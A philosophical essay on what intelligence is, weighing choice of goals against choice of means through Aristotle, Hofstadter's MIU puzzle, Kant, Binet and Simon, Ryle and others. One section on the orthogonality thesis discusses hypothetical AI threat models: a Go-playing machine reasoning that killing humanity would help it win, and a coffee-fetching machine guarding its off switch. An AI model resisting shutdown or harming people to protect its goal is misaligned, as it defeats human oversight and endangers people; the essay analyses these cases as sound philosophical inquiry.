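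These standards help us judge whether a goal suits an agent, but not whether anyone ought to have it. He can use them to criticise a drug habit that destroys a person's capacity to care about anything, or even a contented chess champion, if chess has left the champion unable to find anything else important. It is harder to use them against a forger who loves the work, does it superbly and has a gang depending on her.

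Kate may see clearly how different her life would be as a surgeon and as an astronaut and still have no way to rank the two. Schmidtz says that at some point the best she can do is pick one and hope to grow into it. He adds that the same is true of means, since someone who needs a car and can't find a best one should eventually buy one anyway. That seems right, and it answers part of the worry about arbitrary choice, because Kate can have a good reason to stop waiting even if she has no reason to prefer surgery to space.

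Schmidtz concedes that some people never choose their final goals and are simply gripped by them, which damages the goal definition more than his own view. He says such a goal can still be rational in a sense, if acquiring it served an end they had at the time. An agent can therefore have a sensible final goal that it never chose. Nor does choosing a goal make it sensible, since the program with a thousand goals on its list can pick one that makes no sense for it.

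### Machines with fixed goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have the final goal of counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible.

Müller and Cannon point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. If the word means that, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, and an agent's final goals are very little evidence of how intelligent it is.

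People often argue that AI could wipe out humanity by combining the thesis with a second premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and humans would not be able to control it. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who worry about losing control imagine a machine with more of the general intelligence that humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. A machine that keeps making paperclips however clever it becomes has only instrumental intelligence. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use the word in different senses, and Müller and Cannon argue that at least one premise is false if they use it in the same sense.

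Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. To be a danger to humanity, it must be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, yet be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. If the machine can look beyond the board and realise that its power supply is relevant, they see no reason why it couldn't also realise that reflecting on its goal is relevant.

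They also contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. This example supports their view less than they suppose, because the general is choosing subordinate goals, much as the traveller does when she looks for a taxi rank. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war, but winning the war was her goal from the start. To reflect on that final goal, she would have to ask whether winning the war was worth it. A machine could be as flexible as the general, and dangerous because of it, without ever reflecting on its final goal.

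A defender of the argument can also drop the claim that the machine is incapable of some thoughts. The machine might understand what people mean when they tell it that some things matter more than Go, and might even consider changing its goal. But it would need a standard for deciding, and if winning at Go is its only final goal, that is the standard it has. Giving up that goal would lead it to win fewer games, so by that standard it should keep the goal. This argument uses the regress of standards to predict what a clever machine would do.

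Müller and Cannon answer such suggestions by pointing out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But people have many goals and often revise one because of another. A machine with a single final goal would have no other goal to compare it with. Moreover, Bostrom's thesis requires only that such machines are possible, and facts about humans can't rule that out.

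Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that any goal is as good as any other, so no human or machine can really reflect on goals. Müller and Cannon reply that this is a substantial assumption, which the argument's defenders have neither stated nor justified. The second is to say that the machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motive to change it. They think this is possible but needs its own argument, and that anyone who had such an argument would no longer need Bostrom's thesis.

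The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is theoretically possible, but then overestimate the chance of hostile AI because of it. Someone assessing intelligence can make the same mistake by concluding from the thesis that an agent's goals are no evidence of its intelligence. Even if any goal could be combined with any level of intelligence, certain goals might still go with certain levels fairly regularly in the agents people actually meet.

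Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, goes further than Müller and Cannon by making the ability to adapt one's motivations part of intelligence. Guan starts from people who perform well without intelligence, such as students who solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure. These examples show that success isn't enough for intelligence, but they don't show that intelligence also requires adapting one's motivations. The students don't understand the mathematics, and they could come to understand it without wanting anything new.

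### Mistaking something else for the choice of a goal

An original move can be excellent evidence of intelligence in choosing means, but it is no evidence that the player has chosen a goal. Assessors are tempted to settle for novelty because it is easier to see than an agent's choice of a goal. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some commentators first took for a mistake. The move was original and strong, but AlphaGo's goal was still to win.

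Disobedience also misleads people about whether an agent chooses its goals. A dog that ignores its owner's whistle and chases a hare may only have an instinct that is stronger than its training, and a printer that jams isn't defying anyone. Obedience doesn't show that an agent hasn't chosen its goals either, since a nun who takes a vow of obedience has made about as large a choice of goal as anyone can. An assessor learns more from what an agent does after it stops obeying, especially if it works steadily towards something else and gives up other things for it.

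A subordinate goal is also easy to mistake for a final one. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why a machine whose job is to fetch coffee might guard its off switch: "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". An observer could mistake this behaviour for a will to live. The test that separates Kate's devotion to surgery from a desire for prestige works here too. If the machine still guards the switch after someone cancels the coffee, it has acquired a goal that no longer depends on the coffee. It may not have chosen that goal, though, because habits can also continue after they stop serving their purpose.

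The assessor can look for evidence of choice by changing something that affects whether the goal is worth pursuing but not how easy it is to reach. If the traveller hears that the restaurant is closed and looks for another, she is only adjusting her means. Suppose instead she hears that an old friend is in the town's hospital and that visiting hours end at nine. The restaurant is still just as easy to reach. If she thinks about it and goes to the hospital, she has weighed one goal against another. If she would have gone to dinner whatever anyone told her, her conduct is not evidence that she chose dinner, however cleverly she found the restaurant.

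Assessors should also avoid crediting an agent with intelligence just because its goal is good. Someone who works to end world hunger has a better goal than someone who collects beer mats, but she may have adopted it from her parents without thinking about it, while the collector may have considered several hobbies and picked the one that suited him. Nor should assessors think an agent stupid because its goal is bad. A swindler's goal is contemptible, but his victims don't usually call him unintelligent.

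## Why choosing means may show more intelligence than choosing goals

The swindler's victims assess his methods separately from his goal. Aristotle made this distinction in *Nicomachean Ethics* when he wrote that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor takes it for granted that he should heal, and an orator that he should persuade, and they deliberate about how to do it.

In Aristotle's account, a doctor chooses means by working backwards from the end, asking what would bring it about. If several things would, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks what would bring that about, and he goes on until he reaches something he can do at once. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle imagines a doctor who reasons that the patient will recover if his body is in balance, that warmth would restore the balance, and that rubbing would produce warmth. The doctor then starts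 with rubbing, the last step he thought of.

Aristotle noticed that geometers solve construction problems in the same way. To construct a square inside a circle, a geometer can imagine the square already there and observe that its diagonals are two diameters crossing at right angles. She knows how to draw those, so she draws them and joins their ends. The philosopher Agnes Callard, who takes this comparison seriously, points out that sketching four roughly equal sides by eye wouldn't solve the problem, because the task is to construct a square and not just to draw something that looks like one.

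Aristotle also thought that we wish for ends but choose means. A person can wish to be immortal, or wish for a particular athlete to win, but would look silly claiming to *choose* these things, because they can't do anything to bring them about.

Abraham draws a similar line and applies it to intelligence. In Abraham's lectures, a person's will settles her values, and her thought then works out how to realise them. He compares himself with the activists of Greenpeace. He and they agree that people ought to protect the environment, and they see the same faults in the present situation, but they devote their lives to it and he doesn't. He puts this down to a decision, and he doesn't suggest that either side is cleverer. He finds talent, which he treats as the same thing as intelligence, only in the choice of an intellectual tool for solving a problem. (He also thinks that prior causes must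 not fix this choice, but one can accept the rest of his view without that.)

Neither writer sets out a step-by-step argument for ranking means above goals, but one can build it from three premises.

1. Whether a means leads to a goal doesn't depend on what the agent would like, so a choice of means can be right or wrong.
2. Finding a means often requires inventing a method, while an agent can adopt a goal without effort.
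3. Two agents with the same goal can differ greatly in intelligence.

The conclusion is that agents show more intelligence in choosing means than in choosing goals.

### The MIU puzzle

Abraham's main example is a puzzle from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The puzzle uses strings of the letters M, I and U. You start with the string MI and may apply four rules in any order, as often as you like.

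1. If a string ends in I, you may add a U. For example, MI can become MIU.
2. You may double everything after the M. MIU can become MIUIU.
3. You may replace three I's in a row with a U. MIIII can become MUI.
4. You may delete two U's in a row. MUUII can become MII.

The question is whether you can ever reach MU.

A natural first step is to experiment. Doubling twice gives MIIII, and replacing three of the I's leaves MUI, which has one I too many. Doubling once more gives eight I's, and replacing two groups of three leaves two over. Sixteen I's leave one over. These failures suggest that MU can't be reached, but they don't rule out a longer route. Some rules lengthen a string and others shorten it, so the route to MU might pass through strings of several hundred letters. As Abraham says, a computer that kept generating strings and looking for MU would never stop.

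The solution is to count the I's and ask what remainder the count leaves when you divide it by 3.

- MI has one I, so the remainder at the start is 1.
- Rules 1 and 4 don't affect the I's.
- Rule 3 removes exactly three I's, so the remainder stays the same.
- Rule 2 can double the number of I's. A remainder of 1 then becomes 2, and a remainder of 2 becomes 4, which is 3 with 1 left over.

The remainder is therefore always 1 or 2. MU has no I's, and 0 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, so nobody can reach MU.

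Abraham gives his students a slightly looser proof, which says that doubling produces powers of two, and these are never divisible by 3. But the count isn't always a power of two, because someone can take three I's from eight and double the remaining five to get ten. Tracking the count's remainder after dividing by 3 fixes the proof.

Counting the I's also helps determine which of the 27 possible three-letter strings the rules allow. Before giving the solution, Abraham says he has no way of knowing this. No rule adds, removes or moves the M, so the only candidates are MII, MIU, MUI and MUU. MUU is excluded because it has no I's, and the other three are easy to reach.

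Everyone who attempts the puzzle has the same goal, and anyone who can divide by 3 can follow the proof. The hard part is thinking to count the I's. A solver could just as well have counted the U's, or asked whether the length of a string can be a power of two. Abraham says that a less talented person wouldn't have thought to count the I's, though anyone can do so once somebody suggests it.

Choosing how to represent a problem can also be part of choosing the means. Following Hofstadter, Abraham replaces M, I and U with the digits 3, 1 and 0. MI becomes 31, and adding a U becomes multiplying by 10. The puzzle is the same, but he believes nobody who saw only the arithmetical rules would think of counting the ones. That is probably too strong, because a solver might write out some of the numbers and look at their digits. Still, the letters make the idea much easier to find.

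### Can only means be right or wrong?

The MU puzzle fits the first premise. Wanting MU to be reachable doesn't make it so, and a solver who counts the wrong thing will fail no matter who is watching.

Most choices of means are less clear-cut. When several means would work, Aristotle's doctor looks for the one that works "most easily and best". Whether each would work is a matter of fact, but which is best depends on what else the agent cares about, as with the traveller's taxi. The MIU puzzle is an unusually favourable example for the argument because the solver doesn't have to give up anything she values to count letters.

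A means that works may also be poor evidence of intelligence. Aristotle observed that people sometimes reach the right action through a false step in their reasoning, and he did not call this deliberating well. A doctor who confuses two diseases may still prescribe the right drug if it treats both, and an assessor who sees only the recovery will give the doctor too much credit.

The premise gives a reason to rank means above goals only if people can't get goals right or wrong in the same way. Hume would have accepted this condition, since he thought that reason can't criticise a final goal. But Abraham can't, because he says in his column that which decision is correct depends on the world and not on us, and that in his opinion this holds for values as well as facts. On this view, a person who adopts a bad value makes a mistake, just as a scientist does in adopting a false theory.

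This causes trouble for his position, because he defines intelligence as the degree of overlap between the decisions a creature freely makes and the correct ones. If there are correct decisions about values, the same definition ought to cover them. Abraham answers by assigning values to a different faculty, telling a reader that intelligence has to do with thought and judgment rather than with desires and values. He could add that getting values right deserves moral credit, while getting theories right deserves intellectual credit. That may be so, but if there are facts about which values are right, people presumably have to find them out, and it is hard to see why that would take no intelligence. His ranking therefore rests on the division between will and intellect, and the first premise does little to support it.

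### Does finding a method take more invention?

The second premise seems obvious when one thinks of wishes. Anybody can wish to be immortal in an instant, while biologists have spent whole careers studying why cells age. The traveller likewise acquired her goal of dinner just by getting hungry.

But these examples compare easy goals with difficult means. People also adopt means without effort, by habit or by copying somebody. For example, the solution to the MIU puzzle is now in print, so anyone can use it by dividing by 3. A fair comparison would be between inventing a method and inventing a goal, and inventing a good goal can be very hard.

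It took intelligence for Hofstadter to set the puzzle's question. Abraham accepts that Hofstadter presumably built the puzzle around its solution, and he asks his students to imagine a solver who had to find the idea unaided. But if Hofstadter had asked for MUI instead of MU, readers would have got there in three moves and learned very little. He found four simple rules and a question about them that most adults can't answer. Mathematicians admire David Hilbert for a similar reason. In 1900 he presented a list of unsolved problems he thought worth working on, and they occupied mathematicians for the next century.

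A defender of the premise can reply that these goals were really means. Hofstadter wanted to explain how formal systems work, and the puzzle helped him do it. Hilbert wanted mathematics to advance. This reply has some merit, but the defender can say the same about nearly any goal that took effort to find. If every such goal counts as a means, the premise becomes true by definition, and the only goals left are those that agents simply find themselves with. Even then, some cases are hard to fit, such as Schmidtz's Kate, who had to look for something to want for its own sake.

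So the second premise is true of many everyday goals, particularly those that come from the body or an employer, but it is false as a general claim about goals and means.

### Agents with the same goal

Moshe, a reader of Abraham's column, gives two good examples of the third premise. In the first, two people work hard at the same mathematical problem, and both use judgment, but one has a disorder that fills his mind with meaningless numbers whenever he sees an equation. In the second, two people can't accept a friend's invitation to his house, and both find it unpleasant to say no. One understands what the friend is going through and finds a tactful way to decline, and the other doesn't. Abraham agrees that judgment isn't enough without ability, though he hesitates to call every ability of this kind intelligence.

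The premise is plainly true, but on its own it shows only that you can't tell how intelligent an agent is from its goal. That would also be true if agents showed a great deal of intelligence in choosing goals, as long as they showed some in choosing means. To compare the two kinds of choice, one also has to change the goal while keeping the skill at finding means the same.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, and Rawls still calls him intelligent. Suppose he has a colleague who is equally good at mathematics and spends the fees on bringing up three children. Most people would rather be the colleague, but I doubt many would call the colleague more intelligent.

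This is better evidence for the conclusion than the third premise, because a large change of goal barely changes the verdict. The verdict is less stable when a goal harms the person who has it. If a man outwits his wife, his doctor and his employer to keep drinking, and dies of it at fifty, people who knew him might call him both brilliant and an idiot.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle wrote that a clever bad man will get what he set out to get, and so will in one way have deliberated correctly, but "he will have got for himself a great evil". Aristotle didn't count this as excellence in deliberation. In a later chapter he called the bad man's ability cleverness, which he defined as the ability to take the steps that lead to a chosen goal and to reach it. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, and otherwise it is mere cunning. Practical wisdom, in his view, requires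 cleverness, but it also requires being good.

Anyone who appeals to Aristotle to show that intelligence lies in choosing means faces a serious objection. He said that we deliberate only about means, but he kept his highest praise for people like the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for themselves and for people in general. Even his concept of choice is not neutral about goals. Price (2016) notes that, for Aristotle, a person may deliberate in pursuit of a goal that will harm him, but the ultimate end of choice is always *eudaimonia*, or a flourishing life. On this view, someone who gives in to temptation against his better judgment acts contrary to his choice, even if he planned carefully.

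How much the objection matters depends on whether "intelligence" means something like cleverness or practical wisdom. Aristotle offers a way to tell which, although he used it for a different purpose. He says that a person who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who makes it by accident in an art or skill, but worse in practical wisdom. A chess master who deliberately loses to a child is still a master, while a person who deliberately ruins her life for no reason is acting unwisely.

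On this test, intelligence looks like a skill. If a physicist gives wrong answers in an examination because she wants to fail, nobody who knows this will think her less intelligent, though they may wonder about her reasons. This supports the view that intelligence lies in choosing means, because it suggests that in ordinary use "intelligent" is closer to "clever" than to "wise".

Aristotle also leaves it unclear how much practical wisdom involves thinking about ends. In the later chapter he says that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it, which seems to limit the intellect to means. But in the earlier discussion, in W. D. Ross's translation, he connects good deliberation with "the end of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". In Greek, as in English, "of which" could refer to the end or to what leads to it. If it refers to the end, then the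 intellect also grasps the right end.

### When the goal is vague

A difficult case can make Aristotle's doctor unsure of a goal that seemed settled. Suppose a woman of ninety has a cancer that surgery might hold back for a year, most of which she would spend in hospital. Without surgery she would probably have four months at home. The doctor knows what each course is likely to lead to, but he can't say which is the better means until he knows what would count as doing well by her.

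Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's phrase for means, literally "things towards the end", covers two relations. A means can cause a separate result, as when a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain. It can also be part of the end, as a good meal is part of a good evening. This report calls the second kind a constituent means.

Looking for the constituents of an end is different from looking for its causes. The traveller who wants a good evening can ask the porter how to get a table, but first she has to decide whether a good evening in this town means a long dinner, a walk round the cathedral or an early night. When she settles on a quiet dinner, she has both found a way to have a good evening and decided what she wants. Philosophers call this specifying an end, and Henry Richardson made it central to his 1994 book on practical reasoning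 about final ends. On his account, we specify an end by adding details, such as where, when or how, so that achieving the detailed version is a way of achieving the original. "A good evening" might become "a quiet dinner near the hotel, and in bed by ten".

This objection is stronger than the one about wisdom because it challenges the comparison itself. To rank choosing means above choosing goals, an assessor has to sort each decision into one group or the other, but specifying an end belongs in both. It is also some of the hardest thinking people do. The traveller's and the doctor's difficulties don't lie in finding causes, even if Kolnai is wrong that all real deliberation is about ends.

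Wiggins thought that Aristotle saw this too, and regarded discovering and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem. Other scholars disagree. In *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, Cammack (2013) argues that Aristotle meant it literally when he said that we don't deliberate about ends. If deliberating about "things towards the end" includes deciding what counts as the end, it is unclear what deliberating about the end itself could be, or why Aristotle denied several times that we do it. Cammack also notes that Aristotle writes of considering, examining, searching for and defining ends, but never of deliberating about happiness.

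Cammack's explanation is that Aristotle reserved deliberation for things in our power. He thought that nature makes happiness the end of human beings, and that healing is the end of medicine, whoever practises it. A doctor can decide to give up medicine, but she can't decide that it should aim at something other than health. Thomas Tuozzo had taken the same side against Wiggins in "Aristotelian Deliberation Is Not of Ends" (1991). In *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?* (1998), Crifasi also replies to Wiggins, and holds that people would still have plenty of use for practical wisdom if they couldn't deliberate about ends, because circumstances can change how a person achieves an end or prevent her from achieving it.

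The text seems to me to support Cammack's reading better, mainly because Wiggins has to find deliberation about ends in Aristotle, who repeatedly denies it. But Cammack's reading supports ranking means above goals less than it might seem to. Cammack stresses that for Aristotle deliberation is only one part of reasoning, and that another part of the intellect grasps ends. So Aristotle could deny that we deliberate about ends and still think we need intellect to understand them. Whatever he meant, the doctor still has to work out what would count as doing well by a woman of ninety.

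### Where intelligence is easiest to see

The three premises do give an assessor a good reason to look at means first. When a goal is definite, the agent and the assessor share a standard that neither can change. Anyone who checks the MIU puzzle solver's work will get the same remainders, whether or not they like her. But assessing someone's choice of goal requires knowing a good deal about what else the person wants and believes, and the assessor's own values can easily affect the verdict.

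The claim that choosing means may show more intelligence than choosing goals is about evidence. It doesn't imply that people use less intelligence in choosing goals. Examiners can mark arithmetic more reliably than essays, but that doesn't mean arithmetic takes more intelligence than writing.

To turn it into a claim about what intelligence is, a defender has to define intelligence as cleverness in Aristotle's sense, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. The cases of the physicist who fails on purpose and the man who counts grass both support this definition. But the ranking then follows from the definition, and the three premises are hardly needed. The definition also leaves out something people call intelligent. If a doctor notices that the old woman keeps mentioning her garden, asks about it, and learns that she wants above all to see it in spring, he has found out what he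 should be trying to do for her. Most people would say he had handled her case intelligently, even though he hasn't found a better way to treat cancer.

An assessor therefore needs to ask how much the goal left open before crediting the means. "Can you reach MU?" is a fully specified goal, so all the credit goes to the choice of what to count. "Do your best for this patient" leaves much of the goal undecided, so a surgeon who operates perfectly without asking the patient what she wants from the time she has left has shown great skill but may have missed the hardest part of the problem.

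## Telling judgment from rule-following

A doctor who asks an old woman what she wants from her last months uses judgment about a goal, and a doctor who sees that the usual drug won't suit her uses judgment about means. On the judgment definition, both act intelligently. But to apply this definition, an assessor must distinguish a doctor who uses judgment from one who only follows rules, and in routine cases the two may write the same prescriptions.

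### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant explained why applying any set of rules requires judgment, which he described as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a given rule. Instructions for telling this would be a further rule, and applying that rule to the case would require judgment again.

A doctor might know every rule in every textbook. If her patient has a bacterial throat infection, the rule is to prescribe penicillin unless the patient is allergic to it.

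1. The patient remembers reacting badly to penicillin when she was fourteen. The doctor has to decide whether that was an allergy.
2. The doctor knows a second rule, under which a rash counts as a sign of allergy and an upset stomach doesn't. The patient had a rash. But she may also have had glandular fever, and people with glandular fever often come out in a rash after taking certain kinds of penicillin, without being allergic.
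3. Under a third rule, doctors should disregard a rash that another illness explains. The only evidence of glandular fever is that the patient's mother was sure of it. The doctor has to decide whether this is enough.

Somebody could add a fourth rule about how far to trust mothers, but the doctor would still have to judge how to apply it. Adding more rules to the textbook would only postpone the point at which she has to decide for herself.

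Kant also wrote that a physician may know many excellent medical rules, and even teach them expertly, yet still misapply them because he lacks the talent for judging or hasn't had enough practice on real cases. Kant thought people can practise judgment but can't be taught it. He recommended examples for sharpening it, but warned that they usually blur a person's grasp of the general principle because real cases seldom fit a rule exactly.

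In a footnote he added that "deficiency in judgment is just what is ordinarily called stupidity", and that it has no remedy. A stupid person can become learned through hard study, so one often meets learned people who show their stupidity when they have to use what they know. Pakalski (2023), in *Kant's Answer to the Question "What is Stupidity?"*, observes that this is awkward for the Enlightenment, whose supporters hoped that people would grow up intellectually and think for themselves. If learned people can lack judgment, the doctor's examination marks are poor evidence of hers. One blunder is also poor evidence, since she may only be inexperienced.

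Something other than a rule has to end the regress of rules for applying rules, but it could be habit or machinery instead of judgment. A thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees because its maker arranged the parts to do so, without a further rule for applying that one. A clerk who has stamped forms for thirty years may do it out of habit, also without consulting a rule.

Kant also used the word more broadly than this report does, since he counted even the most obvious application of a rule as judgment. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, distinguishes three things people call judging. One is simply applying a rule, which machines often do extremely well. Another is knowing when a rule applies, as the doctor must with the rash. The last is finding a new rule in an exception. The doctor who first suspected that the rashes in patients with glandular fever meant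 something must have done this, seeing that the cases didn't fit what everyone believed about allergy without dismissing them as meaningless. In this report, "judgment" covers the second and third of these, but not applying a rule to a case that it plainly settles.

Even when it is clear whether a rule applies, much may be left to decide. Kant thought that mathematicians could specify in advance which cases their rules apply to. This is true of the MIU puzzle, where anyone can see whether a string ends in I. But a solver learns from the rules only which moves are allowed, and could apply them without error yet never think to count the I's.

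### What Binet and Simon asked children to do

Binet and Théodore Simon reached a view like Kant's while trying to find out which children in Paris needed special classes. They didn't want to rely on doctors' impressions or on parents, who might coach a child to seem slow if the institution offered free board. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), they called judgment the fundamental faculty and used the term to include practical sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances.

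Binet and Simon argued for putting judgment first by showing that people can lack other abilities and still be intelligent. Francis Galton, the first person to try to measure intelligence, had believed that it depended on sharp senses (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*). Binet and Simon replied that Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. A good memory was not enough either. They were studying a girl whose memory was far better than their own, and they still classed her as an imbecile, then a technical term.

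The whole examination took at most twenty minutes, with about two minutes for each test. The children had nothing to read or write, because Binet and Simon wanted to measure intelligence and not schooling. In the easiest tests, the examiner checked whether the child's eyes followed a moving lighted match, whether the child would grasp a small block of wood placed against the hand, and whether the child, offered a piece of chocolate and then a cube of white wood about the same size, would try to eat only the chocolate. Binet and Simon admitted that tests like these hardly measure judgment, which they thought nobody could test in a child under two.

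With older children, they paid more attention to absurd mistakes than to ordinary ones, and they designed some tests to invite absurd replies. In one, the examiner showed the child several pairs of lines, asked each time which was longer, and then, without warning, showed a pair of equal length. A child who still named a longer line was following the pattern of the questions instead of looking at the lines.

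An absurd answer is good evidence that a child lacks judgment, but a sensible answer is weaker evidence that she has it. The child who says "they're the same" may have weighed the examiner's question against what she saw, or she may just be used to reporting what she sees.

Binet and Simon also found that their own instructions were subject to something like Kant's regress. They said that reading the instructions wouldn't make anyone a good examiner, and that people could learn only by example and imitation, preferably at their school. Beginners' two main mistakes were to write down only the results, without the small observations that gave them meaning, and to talk so much that they helped the child without realising it.

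### Ryle and the way a thing is done

Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that acting intelligently does not require a separate, earlier act of considering what to do. People can consider things stupidly, so the considering would itself have to be intelligent. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent consideration, that consideration would need an even earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. If he is right, an assessor who wants to know whether a doctor used judgment does not have to find out whether she privately deliberated before she picked up her pen.

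Hertzberg's *Acting Automatically* (2023) restates the argument using the example of an instruction manual. To follow the manual, you have to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If people could do skilled things only by following instructions, they would need further instructions for following the first ones, and so on without end. So people must use some skills without instructions.

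Kant's regress is about rules, and he concluded from it that people need a special talent. Ryle's is about acts of thinking, and he concluded that intelligence lies in how a person does something and doesn't have to come from a prior thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he expressed this by saying that "knowing how" is logically prior to "knowing that". By "knowing that" he meant considering recipes and other maxims to guide what one does, and by "knowing how" he meant being able to act intelligently without considering them.

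Ryle's opponents can reply that an expert consults the rules implicitly, too fast to notice. Ryle called this a "not unfashionable shuffle". He objected that a person can accept all the right maxims explicitly and still act stupidly, so it doesn't help to say that she also accepts them implicitly. Kant's learned physician is an example of such a person.

If intelligence lies in how a thing is done, an assessor should look for a pattern in what someone does across changing conditions. Ryle asked whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye was lucky or skilled, which one shot can't settle. If he has the skill, he will get on or near the bull's-eye again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. James used a similar pattern to distinguish Romeo from the iron filings.

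Ryle later denied that people have a measurable general stock of intelligence. In a passage that a lecturer at the University of the West Indies gives to students, Ryle compares the idea to asking how much efficiency there is in British Railways. You can compare this year's punctuality or accident rate with last year's, but the figures don't add up to a quantity of efficiency. The lecturer accepts that "intelligently" describes how people do particular things, but doubts that this rules out a general account of intelligence. A quick marathon takes far longer than a slow 1,000 metres, yet "quick" means the same for both, roughly that the runner took much less time than is normal for the distance. "Intelligently" might work the same way. An assessor would then have to compare each performance with what is normal for that activity, but could still say what the intelligent ones have in common.

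### The footballer whose skill flows

Abraham uses the example of Franz Beckenbauer, a German football defender whom people called a genius. He thinks Beckenbauer may have been highly intelligent, but only if he made his decisions by judgment. If they simply came from an intuitive understanding he was born with, Abraham doesn't think we should credit him with high intelligence. Similarly, he says a sheep isn't moral just because it harms no one.

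A reader called Yosef asked why this didn't count against Einstein, whose genius was also intuitive. Abraham answered that a footballer plays in real time and very quickly, so he probably isn't judging, whereas Einstein thought before he arrived at his theories. He added that this was only his impression, and that the principle mattered more than the example.

Moshe, another reader, pointed out that Einstein also did some of his thinking automatically. He surely knew what 1 + 2 was without using judgment, and perhaps he solved simple equations that way too. A first grader has to look for a method and settles on counting fingers. Abraham could accept the odd-sounding conclusion that the child shows more intelligence than Einstein in adding 1 and 2, since nobody admires Einstein for that sum.

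The example is harder for him when the sum is part of something larger. Doing the easy steps automatically leaves a physicist attention for the hard ones, and a physicist who had to deliberate over every addition would never develop a theory of gravity. So an intelligent performance can include many automatic steps. The same may be true of a footballer, who can look for a teammate because he doesn't have to think about his feet.

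The philosopher Carlotta Pavese defends the footballer on broader grounds. In *Intelligence Socialism*, she opposes what she calls elitism, the view that mathematics, chess and other intellectual skills show intelligence in a way that football and carpentry don't. She traces this view to Binet and Simon, and says their tests covered only verbal, logical and mathematical skills. That isn't quite fair, because their series began with physical tasks such as grasping a block of wood.

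She first argues that all skilled behaviour aims at a goal, adapts to circumstances and improves with experience, which many researchers treat as marks of intelligence. Her evidence for improvement includes workers who had rolled more than ten million cigars over seven years and were still getting faster. This example is weaker than the others, because workers can get faster at the same movements without finding better ones, and she herself says that repetitive assembly-line work is at odds with intelligence.

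Dick Fosbury is a much better example. In 1963 he could barely clear the qualifying height for high-school competitions. Jumpers then usually went over the bar face down, and Fosbury kept knocking it off with his legs. He reasoned that going over backwards would let him lift his legs more easily as his hips came down, and he worked out a curved run-up to go with the jump. In 1968 he won the Olympic gold medal.

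Fosbury did much of this thinking between jumps, so someone who shares Abraham's view could say that Fosbury showed his intelligence in planning and his body then carried out the plan. Pavese replies that athletes also have to solve new problems while they are performing, because they can't have stored a response to every combination of wind, surface, equipment and opponent. Even twenty features with two possible values each give 1,048,576 combinations. But a short rule, such as "pass to the teammate furthest from a defender", could still cover them all.

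She also argues that thought is fast enough for sport. In elite cricket, the ball takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds to reach the batter, and researchers estimate that people can make a non-automatic response in as little as 0.12 to 0.18 seconds. This undermines Abraham's reason for doubting the footballer, but it doesn't show that the footballer is thinking. The researchers' estimate is the minimum for responding at all, and weighing two passes may take longer. Even if, as Pavese says, no other mental process is as flexible as conscious thought, athletes may not need it for every new problem, because a less flexible process might be flexible enough.

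Her most effective argument uses a mathematician called Jane, who thinks hard about a problem, leaves it, and finds the next day that the solution comes to her and she only has to check it. Jane didn't consciously control the central part of the work. If the footballer shows no intelligence because he didn't deliberate at the decisive moment, then Jane shows none either. Abraham could reply that Jane chose the problem and checked the answer. But a footballer also works on his passing in training, and afterwards he can see which passes were mistakes.

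Pavese is therefore right that speed and ease don't disqualify the footballer, but she hasn't shown that every fluent performance involves judgment. Abraham's conditional claim holds in a weaker form. A player who would make the same pass whatever his teammates were doing is carrying out a trained movement. The assessor can test for this by asking what he does when something relevant changes, such as when his usual receiver starts to limp. If he then looks for someone else to pass to, and also adapts in other situations he hasn't trained for, it matters little whether he could say what he was thinking. Whether his judgment must also be free, as Abraham requires, is a separate question.

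### Reckoning and judgment

The footballer's judgment depends on noticing what his teammates are really doing. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith puts this kind of attention to the world at the centre of his account of judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he summarised in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He contrasts judgment with reckoning, a word he takes from Thomas Hobbes. A system that reckons works on the representations it receives, sometimes brilliantly, but has no stake in whether they fit the world.

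Smith's first requirement is that a thinker hold its representations answerable to reality. He imagines seeming to see his coffee cup jump two inches into the air. Because he knows that cups don't do this, he wouldn't believe it. He would take it as a sign that he had made a mistake and try to find out what it was. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, or that the cup had held something other than coffee.

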